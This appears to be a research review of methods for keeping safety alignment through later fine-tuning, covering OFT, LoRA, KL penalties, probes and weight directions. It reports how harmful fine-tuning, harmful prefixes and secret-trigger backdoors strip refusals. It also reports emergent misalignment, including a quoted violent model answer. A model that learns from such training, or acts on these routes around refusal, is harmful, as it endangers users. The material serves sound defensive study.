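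The protection also depends on which answers supply the reference gradient. In DPO on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 1.94 with a gradient from helpful answers alone and 3.17 with one from truthful answers alone. When the gradients were not recomputed, the score was 1.50. OGPSA took about 60% longer than plain SFT but less time than mixing in 10,000 general examples. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a related projection in reinforcement learning, with 1,000 general examples as the reference.

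Sun and colleagues' LoRA results contradict those of Mou and colleagues. LoRA followed instructions worse than full fine-tuning even after SFT alone, scoring 51.20 against 57.12 on Llama. The most likely reason is the learning rate, since Sun and colleagues used 0.0001 for LoRA, ten times the rate in *Decoupling Safety*, while both studies used 0.000001 for full fine-tuning. The training data and tests also differed, so this explanation is a guess, but Shuttleworth and colleagues were able to reverse the ranking of LoRA and full fine-tuning by changing the learning rate.

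### Refusal training without OFT

None of these refusal experiments includes OFT, and RoPO's preference data were about the quality of answers in general. The evidence that limiting weight change reduces the loss of ability from refusal training therefore covers only LoRA and projections. The experiments also did not measure excessive refusal, which did much to lower the scores. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not count refusals of harmless requests, Mou and colleagues noticed them only by reading outputs, and Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest, a benchmark designed to measure such refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a method for making reasoning models safer, reports refusals of harmless requests. But it uses rank-32 LoRA in every configuration, citing evidence that LoRA preserves abilities, so its results cannot isolate the effect of the constraint.

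Adding OFT to Mou and colleagues' experiment would be easy, but the outcome is hard to predict. Refusal seems to need very few directions, while an OFT update usually acts in all of them. But Huang and colleagues found that OFT's rotations were concentrated in particular layers and directions, so training might find a fairly contained rotation that produces refusals. They also suspect that OFT disturbs general abilities through these concentrated rotations.

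## Limiting the outputs instead of the weights: KL penalties and reinforcement learning

Instead of restricting the weights, developers can limit how far a model's answers shift by adding a KL penalty, most often in reinforcement learning.

### The objective and its solution

In reinforcement learning, each answer y to a prompt x earns a reward r(x, y). With a KL penalty, as Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) write in *Retaining by Doing*, training maximises

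E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

E is the average over the model's own answers, and π and π₀ are the trained and reference models, as in DPO. The KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

summed over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

If the model could take on any probabilities at all, the best choice would be

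π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This follows because the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is never negative. No weights appear in the formula, so full fine-tuning, LoRA and OFT would all aim at the same π*.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and they earn rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 1, the better answer's probability is multiplied by e (about 2.72) and becomes 73% after rescaling. The KL divergence is 0.11 nats. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰ (about 22,000), and the better answer's probability is nearly 100%. The divergence is still only 0.69 nats, the natural logarithm of 2.

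The result also depends on the starting probability. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the final share of correct answers, and the same formula applies to refusals. If the model refuses 1% of the time before training and only refusals earn the reward, β = 1 raises the share to just 2.7%, while β = 0.1 raises it to 99.6%.

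### Why a disposition is cheap

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, of all the output distributions containing only acceptable answers, the one closest to the original model in KL divergence drops the unacceptable answers and keeps the rest in their original proportions. If the original model gave acceptable answers with total probability p, the new distribution's KL divergence from it is −ln p. A model that refuses a certain request 1% of the time can therefore learn to refuse it every time with a KL divergence of as little as ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

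The length of the answer doesn't affect this KL divergence, because once an answer has begun as a refusal, the remaining words can keep the probabilities they had before. Changing the wording throughout produces a much larger divergence. If an answer contained 200 independent choices between two equally likely words, and training raised the probability of one word in each pair from 50% to 73%, the total would be about 22 nats.

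More generally, the divergence splits exactly into a part for how often the model refuses and a part for how it words its refusals and its other answers. A disposition such as refusing can change through the first part alone. But the divergence doesn't distinguish changes in disposition from changes in knowledge. Switching a one-word factual answer from right to wrong also adds 4.6 nats if the model previously gave the wrong word 1% of the time. Losing a refusal adds as little divergence as gaining one, so a modest limit on KL divergence allows either.

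### Where the divergence falls within an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for this shortcut in real models. They compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B with their base versions. Using 330 harmful requests paired with prewritten harmful answers, they measured how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed at each token of the answers. The probabilities differed far more at the first few tokens than at later ones.

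The safety-trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests. Such openings can prevent most harmful answers even without safety training. When Qi and colleagues started the base Llama's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The safety-trained Llama gave harmful content 42.1% of the time when they started its answers with the first five tokens of a harmful one.

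Their explanation is that training seldom covers what should follow a harmful opening. People don't write example answers in which the model begins to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces harmful openings, so training never penalizes it for them.

Later fine-tuning also changes the first tokens most. Qi and colleagues trained the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. They then tried a loss that resists change at those positions. For the token in position t, it is

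−(2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log [π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ)] ),

where each probability depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens, and π₀ is now the safety-trained model. Qi and colleagues derive this loss from reinforcement learning with a separate KL penalty at each position. It behaves like ordinary SFT at first, but the pull towards a training token weakens as that token becomes more likely than it was under π₀. They set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 afterwards. Once training has doubled a token's probability, the pull is 40% of its ordinary strength where βₜ is 2, and still 97% where it is 0.1.

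The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully after further training. Before it, both models were below 2%.

| Further training | Llama, ordinary SFT | Llama, constrained | Gemma, ordinary SFT | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Posing as an absolutely obedient agent | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Harmful answers after a secret trigger (tested with the trigger) | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
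| Summarising conversations | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The constraint reduced performance only slightly on most of the harmless tasks. The exception was mathematics, where Llama's score rose from 25.5% to 37.4% with the constraint and to 41.7% without it. Harmless training did almost no damage to Gemma even without the constraint, so there was little damage for it to prevent.

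This constraint protects alignment only if whoever does the later training uses it. Qi and colleagues suggest it for companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, but anyone who has the weights can train without it.

They also tried to deepen the alignment itself by training on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. After this training, starting the answer with five harmful tokens led to a harmful answer 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. The model also stayed safer after fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO in stages deepens alignment in a similar way. Staged training suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, and the models resisted harmful openings better.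 Shallow alignment is therefore not inevitable, but a training method that keeps the KL divergence low will tend to favour it.

### Does the divergence predict forgetting?

The usual KL penalty covers only the training prompts, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence measured on the new task alone predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere.

"RL's Razor" trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, trying dozens of settings for both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

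To find out why, they used a small network that they could train hundreds of times. It learned to answer each picture of a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, odd or even, and they measured forgetting on pictures of clothes. The forward KL divergence on the digits, KL(π₀ ‖ π), explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models it explained 71%. The forward divergence averages over the reference model's answers. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's answers instead, and that divergence explained 93% in the small network.

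Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. Their total size explained 34%, or 58% when each change was weighted by the parameter's importance to the old task. This counts against the idea that limiting weight change is the best way to limit forgetting, though Shenfeld and colleagues did not examine the angles between neurons or train with OFT.

In their most convincing test, they worked out which correct labels for each digit would move the network least from its original probabilities, and used those labels for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. On this account, learning a solution close to what a model already does protects it from forgetting. Reinforcement learning tends to find such a solution because it is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just written.

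Chen and colleagues agree about on-policy data but found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle. Their tests of forgetting included two safety datasets. When they trained the 8-billion-weight Llama on general knowledge, SFT lowered its scores on the other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning caused no average loss on those tasks and improved general knowledge more than SFT did.

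Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same in every case except Llama's instruction following, so the penalty is not the main reason that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. SFT also caused little forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

Across the smaller models, forgetting had a correlation of only 0.52 with the KL divergence on the new task. The correlation may be low partly because it combines different tasks. When the 1-billion-weight Llama was trained on its own correct answers, the divergence was 39 for general knowledge and 797 for the arithmetic puzzle, yet the model forgot more after training on general knowledge. Even within one task, though, there was sometimes less forgetting in the run with the larger divergence.

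*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking exception, in which the reinforcement-learning model kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. But the experiment doesn't directly test the claim in *RL's Razor*. Rojas Nunez and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, and they measured the divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task.

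### Reinforcement learning in PEFT-Arena

If on-policy training already prevents most forgetting, a limit on the weights has less left to prevent. Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to repeat part of their comparison. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points, for full fine-tuning, OFT with blocks of 32 and LoRA of rank 8. These changes are calculated from the scores, because some of the changes printed for Llama do not match the scores.

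| Model and subject | Full: subject | Full: general | OFT: subject | OFT: general | LoRA: subject | LoRA: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | +12.3 | +1.7 | +12.6 | +1.9 | +11.6 | +1.3 |
| Qwen, medicine | −0.1 | −3.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.7 | −4.2 |
| Llama, mathematics | +2.0 | −0.8 | +2.2 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −0.9 |
| Llama, medicine | +4.4 | −1.2 | +3.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 | +0.5 |

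With reinforcement learning on the Qwen mathematics task, all three methods learned about as much as OFT's best SFT run, and general ability rose slightly. OFT's lead over LoRA in general ability was 5.2 points with SFT but only 0.6 with reinforcement learning. Full fine-tuning scored more than 14 points higher in general ability with reinforcement learning than with SFT, a larger gain than any weight limit produced in the SFT runs on the same task.

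OFT kept about four points more than the others after medical training on Qwen, but the models had all learned almost no medicine. After mathematics training on Llama, it lost about two points more than the others. Each configuration was run only once, so neither gap is strong evidence.

OFT may have an advantage in longer reinforcement learning runs. Huang and colleagues found that extended training hardly changed how often a model's single answer was right, but reduced the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right. This chance fell more with full fine-tuning and LoRA than with OFT.

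### Choosing the prompts for the penalty

A developer who knows what a model should keep can compute the KL penalty on related prompts. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on conversation, applying the penalty to mathematics prompts during the second stage. For the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, the forward KL penalty prevented 71%, 73% and 45% of the decline in mathematics performance that occurred without a penalty.

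The usual reverse divergence prevented 68% and 26% of the loss on the two smaller models, but the largest model did worse with it than with no penalty. The paper's own method, CoKL, applies the forward divergence only to the mix of correct answers, so the model can still learn to give correct answers more often and stop giving incorrect ones. Models trained with CoKL retained about as much mathematical ability as those trained with the full forward penalty, and learned conversation somewhat better.

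Developers can combine such a penalty with a limit on the weights. RoPO already does this, because it trains with DPO, which has a built-in KL limit. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) adds a KL penalty and three other remedies to LoRA, which alone caused catastrophic forgetting in a model that retrieves skills for AI agents. Neither study shows how much a rotation would help when added to a KL penalty on the same prompts.

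Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues applied the idea to dispositions in *Selective Generalization*. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which can make a model misbehave well outside medicine, an effect called emergent misalignment. They wanted the model to give bad advice on medical questions but behave well elsewhere. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers for protecting its good behaviour, but these did not cover every situation in the test.

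They compared seven ways of protecting alignment, some of which used these examples. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100, and answers below 80 counted as misaligned because the original model's answers never scored below 80.

Mixing the examples into the training data slightly worsened the model's general behaviour. Giving them more weight improved that behaviour, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The two best trade-offs came from a KL penalty on the same examples and from DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. Two methods that restrict LoRA's weight changes to chosen subspaces did poorly. Neither was OFT, but the result suggests that a geometric limit can fail to preserve the behaviour it is meant to protect.

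It isn't obvious why the penalty worked better than mixing, but one possible reason is that it uses more information from each example and doesn't introduce a new style. Ordinary training on an example pulls the model towards one written answer, which may come from another source, while a KL penalty penalises changes to any of the model's own next-token probabilities.

A second experiment used a two-billion-weight Gemma model, trained to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the proposed answer was always right. The model improved at mathematics but also became sycophantic, agreeing with false claims even when it could give the correct answer itself. The protective examples showed the assistant correcting users about capital cities.

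The KL penalty again looked promising, but gradient projection, the technique behind OGPSA, achieved the best balance. The results varied widely across six random seeds. Only protective examples about common divisors prevented sycophancy on common divisors, so the penalty may not protect behaviour far beyond the prompts a developer thinks to include.

These tests were also easier than many real cases, because anyone who inspected the training data could have guessed what might go wrong. Every method improved alignment but reduced learning to some extent.

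### Does a KL penalty make alignment last?

A KL penalty during alignment training does not guarantee that the model will stay aligned after later training. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to make Mistral and Qwen models safer, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions or school mathematics. The models became less safe as they moved away from their aligned versions, under both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

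Across 48 settings on Mistral, most runs moved the model by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token. Over a 300-token refusal, even 0.02 nats per token would add up to 6 nats. If all of that change fell on one dangerous request, it could turn a 1% chance of complying into a certainty.

Their remedy, FRPO, prepares for this drift during alignment. It looks for a model whose reward stays high across all the models within a given KL divergence of it. In practice, it replaces the average reward with

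−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)],

which gives extra weight to the worst answers. Suppose a model gives safe answers, worth 1, 99% of the time and unsafe answers, worth 0, the rest of the time. Its average reward is 0.99, but with λ = 0.2 its FRPO score is only 0.82. Training therefore has a strong reason to remove the last unsafe answers, which are the ones that later fine-tuning could cheaply make common.

FRPO models kept more of their refusals through later fine-tuning than models trained the standard way, and learned the new tasks about equally well. The refusals lasted even longer when Sabbaghi and colleagues weakened the KL penalty during alignment, which let the model move further from its starting point. A tight limit may therefore protect what a model already has but leave newly trained behaviour easier to undo.

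FRPO also protected mathematical ability during later training on programming. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics to about 73% accuracy, using either standard reinforcement learning or FRPO, then trained it on programming with a rank-16 LoRA. Mathematics accuracy fell to 42.3% in the model first trained with standard reinforcement learning, and to 64.5% in the one first trained with FRPO at its best setting. Their programming scores were almost identical. The programming training limited the weights in the same way for both models, so the 22-point difference came from how they had first learned mathematics.

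## Measurements inside models: whether knowledge and disposition come apart

A limit on weights or outputs can preserve knowledge while a disposition changes only if the two are at least partly separate inside the model. Behaviour alone cannot show whether they are. If a fine-tuned model answers dangerous requests more often, it may have stopped recognising the danger (a loss of knowledge), or it may still recognise the danger and answer anyway (a change of disposition). Researchers have therefore examined activations and weights directly. Harmfulness and refusal are fairly separate in activations, but much less so in weights.

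### Probes on 138 fine-tuned models

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, by Cao, Lyu and colleagues, uses linear probes, which compute a score v · h + b from the hidden state h, the list of numbers a layer passes on for one token. Cao and colleagues gave aligned chat models 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and fitted v and b so that the harmful ones scored higher. They then froze the probes and applied them to fine-tuned versions of the same models. They could therefore test whether the distinction between harmful and harmless requests survived in the same form, whereas probes refitted to each version would show only that it survived in some form.

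They fine-tuned eight models with 8 to 32 billion weights on five harmless datasets: two of general instructions, one of programming instructions, one of school mathematics and one of medical exam questions. Training with LoRA, using three random seeds per dataset, produced 120 fine-tuned models. They also fully fine-tuned two of the eight on the three instruction datasets, which produced 18 more. In 84 of these 138 models, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points. Almost all of the 84 had been trained on instructions. Training on mathematics weakened refusal in only one of the eight original models, and training on medical questions did not weaken it in any.

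The probes covered two positions. At the last token of the request, the model has just processed everything the user asked. A few fixed tokens follow, called the chat template, which hand the turn to the assistant. At the last of these, the model computes the first token of its answer. At each position, Cao and colleagues measured the separation

d′ = (m₁ − m₀) / s,

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of harmful and harmless requests and s is the spread of scores within each group. The table gives the median share of the aligned model's separation that remained after fine-tuning.

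| Fine-tuned models | End of the request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal weakened (84) | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Refusal kept (54) | 1.01 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, every model kept at least 0.97 of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.8% of the time, even in a model that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, the scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless requests, which had stayed the same. In models whose refusal had weakened, the gap between the average scores shrank to 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Together, these two changes leave about 0.41 of the original separation, close to the measured median.

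The drift followed behaviour closely. Across all 138 models, the separation left just before the answer had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the rise in harmful answers, compared with 0.16 at the end of the request. The pattern also held for individual requests, scored on a scale where the aligned model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful request is 1. After one such fine-tune, Llama-3.1-8B listed tools for scraping email addresses when asked. The score for that request just before the answer had fallen from 0.65 to 0.01, while the score at the end of the request had risen slightly, from 0.84 to 0.90. A request about growing resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30 just before the answer, yet the model still declined it, so a lower score indicates a tendency to give harmful answers but doesn't guarantee one.

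The drift also came early. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation before the answer had halved by step 25 of 200. By then, harmful answers had risen by 9 points, out of an eventual rise of 22.

Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did on the same models and datasets. Llama answered an average of 44% of harmful requests after LoRA and 76% after full fine-tuning, compared with 0.7% before. For Qwen3-8B the averages were 27% and 52%, compared with 3.1%. The learning rate for LoRA was ten times that for full fine-tuning, in line with the ratio Biderman and colleagues found best, so the comparison is fairer than many. But LoRA changed only the attention matrices, and Cao and colleagues did not match the models for how well they had learned the new data, so the LoRA models may have changed less overall. Eighteen OFT runs on the same two models and three datasets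 would extend the comparison to rotation.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. The drift before the answer may cause the lost refusals or only occur alongside them.

A high score also does not guarantee that the probe detects harmfulness itself, because the harmful and harmless requests came mostly from different datasets, which differ in style as well as content. On requests from new sources, the probes worked less well even in the aligned models. On these requests, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer. The loss is still greater just before the answer, but the finding that nothing is lost at the end of the request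 holds only for the original datasets.

Some of the change at the position before the answer is unrelated to harm. A control probe that distinguished long requests from short ones kept 0.58 of its separation there in models with weakened refusal and 0.72 in the others. Fine-tuning evidently disturbs this position in general, as expected where the answer begins. The harmfulness probe lost more separation than the control in models with weakened refusal, but less in the others. Refitting the harmfulness probe to each fine-tuned model raised the median from 0.38 to 0.67, so part of the apparent loss was a change in how the model represents the distinction.

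The two positions also seem to carry different information. Cao and colleagues tested harmless requests written to look harmful, which aligned models often refuse. In the aligned models, the probe at the end of the request flagged 1% to 6% of them, while the later probe, before the answer, flagged 47% to 83%. The later probe therefore comes close to measuring the inclination to refuse. The correlation of −0.87 is less surprising as a result, because both quantities largely track refusal. The more informative result is that the earlier probe hardly changed.

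Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fitted probes for harmful prompts to three base models, which had received no safety training. The probes scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 95% to 98% in the aligned versions. A classifier that used only word frequencies did so 83% to 85% of the time. Most of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones therefore comes from pretraining, and alignment mainly trains the model to act on it. Similarly, Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that post-training did not change where facts are stored and barely changed the direction for truthfulness, but the direction for refusal differed between the base and post-trained models.

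### Does safety have its own directions in the weights?

If refusal also occupied its own directions in the weights, a developer could keep those directions fixed and train everything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the strongest directions of the difference. They then trained the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions.

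The alignment directions contained no more of either update's squared size than random directions did. But the part of each update inside them affected both mathematics and harmfulness more than an equally large part elsewhere. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a strong effect, and that the directions are not specific to safety.

The overlap appears less even than this in their results. In Llama-2-7B, training on harmful answers raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a five-point scale. Keeping the strongest half of the directions preserved 52% of that rise, while random choices of the same size preserved 21% to 25%. For mathematics, the strongest half preserved 60% and random choices 50%. Keeping the strongest directions rather than random ones therefore mattered more for harmful behaviour than for mathematics in this model, though the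 smallest Llama showed hardly any difference between the two tasks in this respect.

In a second test, Ponkshe and colleagues trained a model on mathematics mixed with harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay in the alignment directions. This reduced mathematics performance faster than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate, so such a filter would make the model safer mainly by undoing its training.

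They also compared the strongest directions of different updates. If safety had its own subspace, the updates from alignment and harmful training should overlap most, since both would act on that subspace in opposite ways. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. They repeated the weight tests on base models tuned only for safety and got similar results. Those results are weaker evidence because the tuning hardly worked, lowering Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54.

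Their last test compared activations. The hidden states for harmful prompts and for mathematics problems varied along overlapping sets of directions, and two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap with each other more than with mathematics. This is compatible with the probe results, because a probe can separate two groups that vary along the same directions, just as a flat surface can separate two parallel sheets of paper. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a particular model can have a direction that controls refusal, but they deny that such directions form a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training.

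Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, take the opposite view, that alignment does depend on a small set of weight directions. They define these by sensitivity, as the directions in which a small step changes the aligned model's output probabilities most. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss of alignment is roughly

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F is a matrix that measures this sensitivity. If only a few directions are sensitive, a random update in a model with billions of weights should almost entirely miss them. Springer and colleagues prove that an update can start by missing them and still drift into them, if the curvature of the new task's error bends the path that way. The distance moved into the sensitive directions then grows at least with the square of training time, and the loss of alignment at least with its fourth power. Doubling a short training run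 would multiply the minimum loss by 16.

The theorem applies only early in training and only where the curvature condition holds. It implies a slow start, but in Cao and colleagues' runs harmful answers rose fastest in the first 50 steps. Their first measurement, at 25 steps, may have come too late to catch a slow start. If Springer and colleagues are right, a developer would have to keep updating the protected directions during training, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that OGPSA worked less well without fresh reference gradients.

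The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the directions in which alignment training had changed the weights most, which are not necessarily the directions in which refusal is most sensitive. A small set of sensitive directions could still exist, but blocking weight changes along them would be useless if mathematics or conversation is sensitive to the same ones.

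### Where refusal returns and where damage goes

Lee and colleagues tested whether finding where refusal fails is enough to protect it. They used LoRA to train six aligned models from four families on up to 100 harmful examples, which nearly eliminated refusals. Frozen probes could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, though less reliably than after Cao and colleagues' harmless training. Lee and colleagues then copied the original model's hidden states into the damaged model at one layer. Copying at an early layer had no effect, but copying at any layer beyond a certain depth restored refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this began at about layer 15.

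That result suggests freezing every layer up to that depth as a defence. Lee and colleagues repeated the training with those layers frozen. With 100 harmful examples, refusal again fell to between 0% and 4% in all six models. In Llama, with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the depth at which copying restored refusal moved up to layer 27 or 28. Training had produced the same behaviour by changing the layers that weren't frozen.

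Freezing the layers still gave some protection. With five harmful examples, the frozen Llama refused at least 91% of harmful requests, while the unfrozen one refused at most 5%. Even with 100 examples, a safety classifier rated fewer answers unsafe when the layers were frozen, because some models gave warnings that did not count as explicit refusals. But training may be able to remove refusal without changing the layers where it can be restored.

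The damage can also be concentrated in a few directions in the weights, though it may not stay that way. After short LoRA training on the attention matrices alone, removing the two strongest directions from each update brought refusal back to between 76% and 100% in four models. On Llama, longer training or training more matrices made this repair less reliable, and the repair failed completely when the training objective spread the update over more directions. OFT updates usually act in all directions, so if OFT training weakened a model's refusals, removing two directions might not bring them back.

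### Adding and subtracting personality traits

Refusal is only one disposition. Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, mapped several others in the weights of six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They trained LoRAs to strengthen or weaken each of five traits from human personality research: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then scaled the updates and added them together, as in

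W = W₀ + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂,

where ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are two finished updates and s₁ and s₂ set their strengths.

Each LoRA shifted its own trait fairly steadily as its strength increased, and the effect of a mixture was approximately the sum of its parts' effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, giving a LoRA a negative strength reversed its trait. Scores on capability tests held up at moderate strengths but fell when the combined strength became large. Raising agreeableness alone made Llama give fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks but refuse more harmless requests. Adding conscientiousness removed most of the extra refusals while keeping most of the reduction in harmful answers.

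This is good evidence that dispositions can change with little loss of knowledge, at least as benchmarks measure it. It is weaker evidence that each trait has its own place in the weights, because small changes add up wherever they are. If T is a trait score and g lists how much it responds to each weight, then for small updates A and B

T(W₀ + A + B) ≈ T(W₀) + g · A + g · B,

even if A and B point in nearly the same direction. The side effects are more telling. The LoRAs also shifted traits they were not meant to change, and some updates were quite similar to one another. A control LoRA, trained to leave all five traits alone, changed how often Llama wrongly apologised after a user's objection almost as much as the LoRA for agreeableness did.

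Baines and colleagues did not try rotations, which combine less simply. Two OFT rotations generally give different results depending on which is applied first, and adding their skew-symmetric matrices gives a third result. For small angles the three results are nearly equal, so mild traits trained with OFT might still mix in much the same way.

### From activations to weights

Two properties that can be separated in a model's activations cannot always be separated in its weights. Suppose a model refuses when the score v · z is high, where z = Wᵀx is the output of one layer for the input x. Changing the weights by ΔW changes the score by xᵀΔW v. Lowering the score by 1 for a particular input therefore puts a single condition on ΔW, which has millions of entries, so a vast number of weight changes would satisfy it. Changes to other layers could also lower the score, which is consistent with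 what Lee and colleagues saw when they froze part of the model and the damage moved elsewhere. The same weights also process every other request, so a change that satisfies the condition may affect mathematics or conversation too.

OFT limits which weight changes are possible, but the limit does not depend on how they affect refusal. For a rotated layer the score is xᵀRW₀v, so R rotates W₀v, the input direction that the score depends on. Suppose this direction originally lined up with the average difference between harmful and harmless inputs. Rotating it by θ then multiplies the gap between their average scores by cos θ. A 5-degree rotation keeps 99.6% of the gap, while a 58-degree rotation keeps 53%, the median in Cao and colleagues' models with weakened refusal. OFT allows both. In real models, smaller rotations in many layers or changes in a layer's inputs could also produce the drop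 to 53%.

OFT could still preserve refusals in practice if training kept the relevant rotations small, but fixing the angles between neurons does not ensure this. Cao and colleagues' models still recognised harmful requests after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the same result with OFT would not count in its favour.

A constraint designed to preserve refusals can do so better than one that doesn't take them into account. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a new task and measured harmful behaviour under four kinds of attack. The average score was 53.8 with nothing frozen and 34.0 when they froze the 10% of weights that mattered most for safety. It fell to 14.7 when they first rewrote the weights in terms of directions taken from examples of refusals, then froze 10% of the new coefficients.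 Like OFT, this method uses a rotation, but only to choose the coordinates for freezing, and it needs examples of the behaviour to be kept. OFT is easier to apply because it needs no such examples, but it provides no information about which directions a refusal depends on.

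## Emergent misalignment experiments: how far a trained disposition spreads

A limit on weight change may also affect how far a new behaviour spreads. Suppose a developer trains a model on a narrow task, and the limit leaves little room to build a new skill for it. Training may instead strengthen a broad trait the model already has, because that trait helps with the task. In that case, a tighter limit would produce a wider change in behaviour.

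The best evidence of how far a trained disposition spreads comes from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by fine-tuning models on ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. None of the answers mentioned the security flaws, yet the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun".

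### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same insecure code

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared rank-32 LoRA with full fine-tuning on Betley and colleagues' data. They trained the base and instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 insecure answers, and trained control copies on secure answers to the same requests. They then sampled 800 answers from each model to eight open questions that did not mention code. A second language model scored the answers, and coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned.

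Across four random seeds, 3.4% of the instruction-following model's answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. For the base model, the figures were 1.8% and 0.1%. After LoRA training on secure code, 0.1% of the instruction-following model's answers were misaligned. With a fifth seed included, LoRA clearly raised misalignment in four of the five.

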